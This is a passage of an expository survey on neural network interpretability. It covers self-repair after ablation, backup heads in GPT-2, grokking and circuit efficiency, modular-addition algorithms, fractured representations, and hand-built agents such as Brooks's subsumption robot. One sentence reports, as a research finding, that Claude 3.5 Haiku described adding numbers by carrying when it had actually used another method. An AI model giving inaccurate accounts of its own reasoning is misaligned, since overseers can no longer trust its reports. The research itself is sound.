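The first mechanism needs no backup component. Before a transformer converts its activations into logits, a step called layer normalization divides them by a measure of their overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the running total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which magnifies everything that remains. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

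Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

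In the second mechanism, components that suppress the answer do so less when an earlier component is removed. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons. When they removed one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

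The third mechanism is closest to what people normally mean by a backup, a component that supplies the answer only when no earlier component has. Rushing and Nanda connect it with the idea that each layer improves on a running guess. They suggest that the first head able to do a job does it and leaves a signal that the job is done, and that a later head does the job if that signal is missing. As evidence, they copied the name movers' input activations into the backup heads' input, and the backup heads began to move names. But they also noticed that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups, so the idea cannot cover the whole model.

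### A switch or a counterweight

A single ablation can't show whether a backup switches on at some point or responds gradually all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response is gradual. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict.

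The researchers then varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees. A setting λ of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the neurons their value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contribution E of many later units followed a straight line:

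E(λ) = own + γλ

A hypothetical unit with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6 contributes −0.4 when the signal is intact, which works against the right verdict. It contributes +0.2 when the signal is removed and +0.8 when the signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and removed cases might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule in all three.

Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a linear trend, all with negative slopes. However, the main experiments cover only one task, and the researchers selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and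 falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

This seems to contradict Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, but their data are compatible with a gradual response. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and they responded more strongly with each name mover removed. A negative slope means that a unit contributes more as the signal weakens. That unit could be a neuron that suppresses the answer less or a head that copies the name more, so the slope doesn't show whether the second or the third mechanism is responsible.

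Some compensation may also be a by-product of how layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output even when nothing has been removed. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added part of the missing content, especially early in the network.

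They suggest that one layer produces several readings of a word and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern, so routine correction of this kind can't explain its backup name movers.

### What an ablation can miss

Self-repair can make a component seem less important than it is when researchers remove it, and the three mechanisms do this in different ways. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary networks in which a component passes on its input, u. In the first, a later part always cancels the component's output, so the network outputs 0 with or without the component. In the second, a later part supplies u only if the component fails to, so the network always outputs u. Removing the component changes neither network's output, even though its net contribution is zero in the first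 and the entire output in the second.

For the same reason, a circuit that can do a task alone may not be the only one that can. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough. Each alone would score perfectly on faithfulness, so a researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other. In GPT-2, a smaller circuit without the backups or the heads that suppress names scored better on faithfulness than the complete 26-head circuit. It came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the complete circuit was off by 0.46.

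To expose such gaps, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from a circuit and from the whole model, then compared their performance. The smaller circuit did much worse than the model because it had no backups. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they removed randomly chosen heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, which showed that even this detailed circuit left out much of the model's backup capacity.

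Gong and colleagues looked for backups by scoring each head on how much more damage its removal does once the name movers are gone. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The heads it picked out depended on which circuit was missing. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. In tests on several parts of the GPT-2 circuit, however, the score was only weakly related to how much each head repaired.

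Rushing and Nanda consider the problem manageable for most circuit research, which only has to decide whether a component matters. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. A large drop, like the one from removing a single attention weight in the chess network, is therefore still good evidence that the component matters, but a small drop can occur either because the component matters little or because other components compensated for its removal.

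### Copies and different methods

Suppose engineers give the depot-seeking robot a second, identical planner that takes over if the first one fails. Removing either planner doesn't change the robot's behavior, yet the robot has only one method and one goal. Suppose they instead pair the planner with the light-follower's two rules. In the training warehouses, removing either the planner or the rules also doesn't change the robot's behavior. Both robots are redundant, but only the second is *heterogeneous*, meaning that its parts use different methods. Moving the lamps reveals the difference, because the second robot then drives to the blank wall if its planner is removed.

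A model can also use different methods without having backups. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two paths, one for rough size and one for the last digit, and neither path can replace the other. Backups and bundles of heuristics are therefore separate properties, and neither implies the other. Self-repair by rescaling doesn't involve a second component that can do the job.

Researchers could test whether backup pathways are copies of one another or use different methods by leaving one pathway working at a time and comparing the pathways' mistakes on inputs where the methods should disagree. Copies should fail on the same inputs. Researchers could also disable earlier parts of the network to see which ones each pathway depends on, or feed one pathway the activations that another normally receives. The same tests would show whether the maze agent's eleven cheese channels are copies.

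The evidence on whether GPT-2's backup heads work the same way as its name movers is mixed. Before the name movers were ablated, four of the eight backup heads closely resembled them, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. These descriptions may not show how the heads work once they take over. When Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the name movers' input, they did the name movers' job, which suggests that at least some of them use the same method.

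An earlier step in the same circuit, which finds where "John" occurred before, more clearly uses two methods. Some heads attend directly to the earlier copy of the word. Others attend to the word after the first "John", where a third set of heads has recorded the preceding word. Disabling the third set should stop only the second method. But both methods give the position of the first "John", so they could equally be steps in one general algorithm.

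We can learn more about heuristics from the model's mistakes than from its backups. Both methods detect repetition, and the circuit avoids whichever name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. Avoiding the repeated name is therefore a heuristic, and having two ways to detect repetition doesn't help when that heuristic fails. A pathway that followed the grammar of the sentence would avoid the mistake, but if GPT-2 has one, it is often too weak to override the heuristic.

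The neurons that suppress answers look more like a collection of narrow rules. When Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head from a small Pythia model, the neurons that compensated most changed from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. If so, the model uses different mechanisms to temper different answers, but this doesn't show how many methods it has for finding those answers.

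## Whether heuristics give way to general algorithms with training and scale

Most of the studies so far examined a network at one size and one point in its training. A network that adds numbers using heuristics might replace them with a general algorithm if it had more training or more weights. On this view, *consolidation*, heuristics are a stage on the way to compact general solutions. The opposite view, *accumulation*, is that training and scale mostly add heuristics and refine existing ones. Both views predict that performance will rise, so we need evidence about mechanisms to tell them apart.

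### A sudden jump after long memorization

The best evidence for consolidation comes from small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which all numbers lie between 0 and 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the examples how the numbers relate.

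In one run, Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the division table. It got nearly all of these examples right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000. It needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of the other half right. They called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

The delay before the network generalizes is shorter with more training data. In another task, when the network was trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

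In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

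The finished network used the Clock algorithm on five circles. When the researchers removed any one circle's contribution to the output, the network's error rose substantially. When they kept only the five circles' contributions, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

They could then look for the same algorithm in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did with only the circles' contribution, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without that contribution.

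| Passes through the data | What happens inside | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorizes the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The Clock algorithm forms gradually | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers fade | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The network had therefore built most of the algorithm before the jump. Accuracy rose suddenly when the memorized answers, which were wrong for new pairs, stopped interfering.

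### Why the general procedure wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. The training program then minimizes

L = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its prediction error by giving the right answers higher logits, which usually takes larger weights. The penalty pushes the other way. If two circuits both give the right answers, training therefore favours the more *efficient* one, which produces the same logits with smaller weights.

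A memorizing circuit has to store something for every example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general circuit does not. Suppose that, for equally confident answers, the general circuit always needs 900 units of squared weight and memorization needs one unit per example. Memorization then needs less squared weight than the general circuit with 500 examples and more with 3,000. They need the same amount at 900 examples, the *critical dataset size* in this invented case. Changing α does not change this size, because α multiplies both amounts.

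Grokking also requires the general circuit to take longer to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two hand-built circuits and found no delay in generalization when both were equally quick to learn, and no generalization when the general circuit was less efficient.

The theory predicts that a network that has generalized will go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it *ungrokking*. When the number of examples was below a certain threshold, accuracy on new pairs fell from 100% to almost zero. The threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory also predicts. They then trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of the threshold. At least six ended with a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits and middling accuracy, 83% in one case.

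These predictions came before the experiments, which makes the explanation much more credible. But it is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay, as it did in the division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the ordinary process of adjusting weights, also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

It is also unclear how common grokking is. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the size of the initial weights controls whether it happens. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalization even in linear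 regression, which has no such competing circuits. A delayed jump in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that one mechanism has replaced another.

A further problem is that the general algorithm in these experiments replaces memorized answers rather than heuristics. A heuristic such as "two even numbers have an even sum" already works for pairs the network has never seen, and it does not need to grow with the data. Varma and colleagues say that the sharp transition depends on the absence of circuits between the memorizing and the general ones, and they expect realistic tasks to have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. Heuristics could plausibly be such intermediate circuits. By the same reasoning, a bundle of heuristics should give way to a general algorithm only if new data keep producing exceptions that require more rules.

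### Two algorithms for the same sum

Even when small networks find a general solution, they can find different ones. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the Clock algorithm, while others used one the researchers called the *Pizza* algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie towards 2, while the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

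The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, but so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on a clock face. The extra factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 6 and 10, and 0 for 5 and 11.

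With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate for these pairs by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only its most important circle, 91.4% with three circles, and 100% with all six. Each circle works somewhat like a heuristic, since it helps with some pairs and is nearly useless for others. The network's perfect score with all six shows that a bundle of imperfect procedures can be right for every input of a task.

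Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design affected which algorithm it learned. Giving the attention heads more freedom to adjust their weights favoured the Clock algorithm, while less freedom or a wider network favoured the Pizza algorithm. Some networks in between may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and no more than 12% of the deeper ones placed the numbers on circles at all. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

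McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues report that this account fits networks with one to four layers.

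The rules that picked out 158 in the subtraction example also worked by overlap. If McCracken and colleagues are right, a network can consolidate its knowledge into a general method and still look like a bundle of partial rules when researchers examine its neurons one at a time.

### Perfect outputs from a fractured network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to leave networks with *fractured entangled representations* instead of consolidating separate mechanisms into general ones. A network is fractured if it uses separate mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network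 reuses one mechanism for each concept wherever that concept applies.

Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Each internal neuron's activations also form an image, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final picture.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. A program then made altered copies of the networks that generated the chosen images. The site had no target image, but over many generations visitors found recognizable pictures, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with an equivalent layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

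The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but they do so differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the picture without a recognizable pattern. The researchers found similar disorder when they examined combinations of neurons, so the disorder is probably not an artefact of looking at neurons individually.

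Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Picbreeder visitors had discovered symmetry long before the skull, so later networks inherited it, while the trained network was trained directly to produce the final image.

However, this experiment differs greatly from training a large language model. The trained network learned only one image, and its training included every pixel, so it never had to handle a new input. Training on many skulls with different expressions might have made a shared representation of symmetry more useful. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it. They also acknowledge that changes to a network's design or training, including regularization such as weight decay, might reduce fracturing. The comparison may also favour Picbreeder, since its visitors probably chose images partly for their symmetry.

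Gradient descent is not necessarily the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's evolutionary method, when given a fixed target image, produced more bloated networks than the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only in networks with certain depths and connection patterns.

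Representations also seem to affect later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) retrained such networks repeatedly on changing versions of their images and found that the unified ones forgot less. But it notes that there is no general method for creating unified networks, which makes the idea hard to test on more complex tasks. The skull therefore shows that a fractured network can produce perfect outputs, but not how often this happens in large models.

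### What happens in larger models

Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say at one point that GPT-4 seems to have unified its methods of adding, but elsewhere acknowledge that it may just have more rules that cover more cases.

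The mistake is weak evidence even about GPT-3, because three trials are very few and a wrong answer does not show that the model uses different mechanisms to add animals and office supplies. In Llama-3-8B, most failures on arithmetic word problems seemed to come from shared neurons in the wrong state, and GPT-3's mistake might have a similar cause.

Studies that follow mechanisms through training provide better evidence. The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia-6.9B appeared gradually and did not seem to replace an earlier mechanism, which fits the view that heuristics accumulate. But even the finished model was poor at addition, so it may not have trained long enough on arithmetic to consolidate its heuristics into a general algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same small set of neurons adds both ordinary numbers and months, which suggests some consolidation. Larger image classifiers tend to rely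 more on shape, but either a general procedure or better heuristics could explain this.

Varma and colleagues describe a proposal by Michaud and others that models learn many separate algorithms, and that larger models do better because they learn more of them. This combines parts of both views, since each algorithm could be fairly general even though scaling mostly adds more algorithms.

Training can also replace a more general mechanism with a narrower one. Aaditya Singh and others found that networks first learned to answer from examples in their input and later, without weight decay, came to rely on answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, the ability to answer from examples persisted. Varma and colleagues, who discuss this result, suspect that circuit efficiency explains it too, but they did not test this.

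### Algorithms carried out in writing

A language model can also carry out a general algorithm without having the whole algorithm in its weights. When it writes out its reasoning, each word or digit becomes part of its next input, so it can break a problem into small steps and use the result of each step in the next.

To answer 4,738 + 2,586 at once, the model has to write the first digit, 7, before the others, although it depends on a carry from the columns to its right. If the model writes out column addition instead, it can start with 8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry 1. The next two columns are 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 and 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. The last is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 7,324.

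In written addition, each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases. The model could memorize these cases or handle them with overlapping heuristics. As long as it also moves to the correct column each time, the procedure works for numbers of almost any length. The general algorithm is then in the sequence of steps, much as it is when a person uses memorized sums to add long numbers on paper.

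Writing down the board after each move would also help a model with a task like Othello-GPT's, because the model could start from that board at the next move.

The procedure's reliability depends on how reliably the model carries out each step. If the model gets each column right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will add two 4-digit numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, but two 500-digit numbers only about 61% of the time. Checking its work can improve its accuracy, but the checks may also rely on heuristics. The model may also use heuristics to choose its next step, and it might follow the right procedure only for problems in a familiar format.

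The written steps must also affect the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Researchers can test whether the steps matter by changing a digit partway through them and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes as it would in column addition, the model is probably using that digit. This test is similar to activation patching, but it changes the text instead of the activations.

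If heuristics are good enough for each short step of written reasoning, training may put less pressure on a model to replace them with an algorithm that solves the whole problem in one pass. But a model that writes out many solutions in training might also learn more general ways to perform the steps.

### Why rising scores leave the mechanism open

A benchmark score only measures how often the answers are right. It can rise because the model has found a general algorithm, learned more heuristics, or written out more steps. The skull experiment is an extreme case, in which two networks with very different internals produce almost the same output for every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two fractured networks can match on all the data that researchers observe but respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

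Even mistakes are hard to interpret without looking at their pattern. Suppose a model has separate rules for the last digit of a sum, and its rules cover 99 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. It will score about 99% on a random test. A model with one general procedure that makes random mistakes in 1% of cases will get about the same score. The first model will always fail on the same pair of digits, while the second model's mistakes will be spread over all of them. Testing each pair separately can therefore distinguish the two models even though their overall scores can't.

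Scores can also mislead about when a mechanism develops. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of training passes while the Clock algorithm was forming. A model's score can also keep rising without a general algorithm forming, if the model is learning more heuristics for cases its existing ones miss.

### Conditions that favour consolidation

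The clearest requirement for heuristics to give way to a general algorithm is that a compact one exists and the network can learn it. Networks readily found one for modular addition, but not for x³ + xy² + y. The network's design also affects how easily it learns an algorithm. For example, the Sokoban agent's grid-shaped memory suited planning.

The training data must also make narrow solutions inefficient. In the grokking experiments, more examples made memorization less efficient. For heuristics, the variety of the data probably matters more than the amount, because extra examples that follow the same pattern do not show where a rule fails. More varied training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agents' behaviour, though this does not show that they acquired a general algorithm. If a task has only a few possible inputs, memorizing them all may remain the most efficient solution.

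Weight decay, which pushes a network towards small weights, also helps. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried. Training must also continue long enough, since networks in these experiments often needed many times more steps to generalize than to fit the training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the order of learning may matter too, because a network that learns basic regularities first can build on them later. They doubt that anyone could arrange all of a language model's training data in the best order by hand.

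A network that consolidates under these conditions may not stay that way. In the ungrokking experiments, the researchers removed most of the training examples without changing the task or adding wrong answers. With further training, the network lost its ability to add pairs outside the smaller set.

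## Agents built by hand from many simple rules

It is hard to find out how a trained network chooses between competing moves. Leela's choices show a preference for safe play, for example, but nobody knows how the network implements it. People who design an agent by hand have to specify how it chooses, or at least propose a mechanism. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and psychology did this long before anyone examined the inside of a trained network, and they arrived at quite different schemes.

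### A robot with layers

In the mid-1980s, most researchers thought that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, as Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Each system passed information to the next, so the robot could not run until all three worked. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the task by behaviour instead. The first layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places that look reachable. The robot works as soon as the first layer is finished, and engineers add each new layer without altering the ones below. Brooks called this design the *subsumption architecture*. He listed eight levels, the later ones including maps and plans, but by 1986 he had built only the first two and part of the third.

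Each layer consists of modules, which are small programs that run in parallel and send short messages along fixed wires. They share no memory, and no central module controls them. A higher layer can *suppress* a message on its way into a module, replacing it with another, or *inhibit* a message on its way out, blocking it. Both effects wear off after a set time. If the higher layer produces nothing, the lower layer's messages get through again and the robot returns to simpler behaviour.

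These are some of the modules:

| Layer | Module | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Runaway | Turns the robot away from nearby objects |
| Avoiding | Collide | Halts the robot if something is directly ahead |
| Wandering | Wander | Picks a new heading about every ten seconds |
| Wandering | Avoid | Bends a heading around obstacles |
| Exploring | Whenlook | Starts a search for open space when the robot has been idle for a few seconds |
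| Exploring | Pathplan | Sends headings towards the chosen place until the robot is close to it |

Suppose the robot is crossing a room towards a far corner when someone steps into its way. Pathplan sends a heading for the corner, Wander sends a random heading, and Runaway sends a command to retreat. Pathplan's messages suppress Wander's, so the random heading has no effect. The heading for the corner goes to Avoid, which treats it as a pull and each object that the sonar detects as a push that weakens with the square of the distance. Avoid adds up these forces, and its result suppresses Runaway's command.

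With invented numbers, suppose the robot is pulled straight ahead with a strength of 1 and pushed away from an object d metres away with a strength of 2/d². A person 2 metres away, 45° to the right, pushes with a strength of 0.5, or 0.35 backwards and 0.35 to the left. Combined with the pull, this leaves 0.65 forwards and 0.35 to the left, so the robot veers about 29° to the left. Once it has passed the person, the push fades and the robot turns back towards the corner. If the person steps directly in front, Collide halts the robot, whatever the other modules are sending. In Brooks's tests, people who walked in front of the robot made it detour, but it still reached its destination.

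Sonar errors sometimes placed the destination behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the push from the wall balanced the pull of the destination (1.4 metres from the wall, with the invented numbers). After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another open path. The robot gave up the unreachable destination even though no module had detected that it was unreachable.

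The system thus uses two kinds of arbitration. Suppression lets one message override another, while Avoid combines several influences into a compromise. The wiring fixes both in advance. Brooks reported no collisions in several hours of operation, although he noted that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly. He had also not finished the vision module for finding open paths, so he used a simpler sonar-based program instead.

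### Tasks that need memory and plans

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued more broadly that traditional artificial intelligence had started from thought and reason, which people know only through introspection, and that its conventions could not account for large parts of intelligence. Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) replied to a companion paper, "Intelligence without representation". Kirsh takes Brooks to hold that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. On this view, an agent rarely needs an internal model because it can look at the world again whenever it needs a fact.

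Kirsh accepts that simple reactions are enough for tasks such as jigsaw puzzles. A piece either fits or does not, and a correct placement never gets in the way of a later one, so the player does not have to look ahead. When someone makes tea for guests, perception can guide the pouring and stirring, but the number of cups depends on how many people there are to serve, and the arrangement of the tray depends on what still has to go on it and on the path to the parlour. In Kirsh's view, simple reactions are enough only if the senses can pick up enough cues and no action does irreversible harm later on. The Sokoban levels with a corridor do not meet both conditions.

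Kirsh also criticizes how such agents choose between competing needs. He describes a robot built on Brooks's principles as having a "refrigerator model of desire", in which it opens the door and its strongest need determines what it takes from what is there. This can work for choosing between hunger and thirst, but someone who would pass up an unappealing breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch is comparing the food in view with food that is absent. People also weigh taste, comfort and diet against each other, and no short fixed ranking of needs reproduces those trade-offs. Kirsh argues that an agent with many desires needs some way to represent and reason about them.

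Narrow rules may also transfer badly. A hand controller that recognises a drinks can by a streak of red will be little use for picking up a coffee cup. Gat describes a "capability ceiling" that subsumption robots hit in practice, reporting that a can-collecting robot called Herbert was unreliable and that upper layers interfered with the workings of lower ones. This interference undermines one of the design's main attractions, that engineers could add layers without touching the old ones.

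According to Kirsh, Brooks argued that researchers had invented convenient models of what the senses provide and then solved planning problems inside those models. Brooks also held that nobody would understand the small part of behaviour that needs reasoning without first understanding the rest. Kirsh strongly supported finding out how far robots without concepts could go, but he was not persuaded that success with wandering and obstacle avoidance showed how to build household robots.

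Kirsh's objection is strong against agents that store and represent very little, but weak against agents made of many simple parts, which can still store information. Even the 1986 robot kept a destination and a running record of how far it had moved. The Sokoban network can plan with small local filters because their results build up in its memory. What such agents can do seems to depend much more on what their parts store and exchange than on how many parts there are.

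### The child who builds with blocks

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that human minds also consist of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. The theory grew out of a robot that he, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot stacked children's blocks using a camera and a mechanical hand, and it needed hundreds of small programs to do so. Even the rule against taking a block that already supports the tower, which seems like common sense, was a problem the team had to solve. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that they found no single method of seeing worked well alone.

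Minsky calls the processes *agents*. In a child who plays with blocks, an agent called Builder turns on Begin, Add and End. Add turns on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to the agents that move muscles. Builder itself only turns on other agents, but together with all the agents below it, it forms an *agency* that can build towers. Minsky compares this with a box made of six boards, which can hold a mouse although no single board could. The comparison shows that a group can do what none of its parts can do alone without anything mysterious being involved.

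Two agents can each use the other, so the agents do not always form a strict chain of command. For example, See may need Move to shift a block so it can check whether another is hidden behind it, while Move needs See to check that the arm's path is clear.

Conflicts arise because the child also has an agent called Wrecker, which may be ready to knock a tower down while Builder is still adding blocks to it. Both are subordinates of Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals under an agent called Play. Play in turn competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky's *principle of noncompromise* holds that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. A long conflict between Builder and Wrecker therefore weakens Play-with-Blocks, and then Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over, without any agent having to understand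 the conflict or judge which side is right.

The principle explains why people shrug off small distractions while their work goes well but are easily distracted once it goes badly. Minsky also uses the scheme to explain why a child called away to bed may kick the tower over. Once Play has lost control, nothing restrains Wrecker, which needs only a moment to act.

Turning this into a prediction would require numbers. Suppose Play starts with a strength of 10 and Sleep with 4, and Sleep gains 1 every minute. Without a conflict, Sleep matches Play after six minutes. If the conflict also weakens Play by 2 every minute, Sleep matches it after two. But Minsky gives no strengths or rates, so the theory fits a child who stops playing after two minutes, six or twenty equally well. One could also explain almost any behaviour by adding another agent, just as one could by adding enough exceptions to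 a goal.

Critics made similar complaints. dyb (2026), in the blog post *Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, notes that the book's 270 short essays contain no experiments, equations or data, and that reviews in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991 read it as philosophy. Singh reports that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presents it in fragments and at several levels of detail. Minsky had anticipated the demand for more detail in an earlier paper, where he replied that detail misses the point if machines that use the theory cannot be made to think, and that he offered his ideas to encourage others to work on the problem. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it gives no reason to believe that human minds settle conflicts by the principle of noncompromise. The block-stacking robot shows that a machine can build towers with many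 small programs, but it had no Wrecker and no need for sleep, so it did not test that principle.

### One good reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the economist Reinhard Selten and their colleagues made claims that are easier to test. They describe the mind as an *adaptive toolbox*, a collection of heuristics that each suit certain kinds of problem. Each heuristic consists of a rule for where to search for information, a rule for when to stop searching, and a rule for making a decision from what the search found.

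Their best-known example, *take-the-best*, decides which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. Each cue has a validity,

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city and W the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, are left out. If being a state capital points to the larger city in 40 pairs and to the smaller in 10, its validity is 40/50, or 80%. The table shows two invented cities, with invented validities.

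| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the top football division | 90% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 80% | no | yes |
| University | 70% | yes | no |
| Trade fair | 60% | yes | no |

Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity. Both cities have a football team, so it moves to the next cue. Only B is a state capital, so the search stops there and the answer is B. It never checks the university or trade fair cues, although both favor A.

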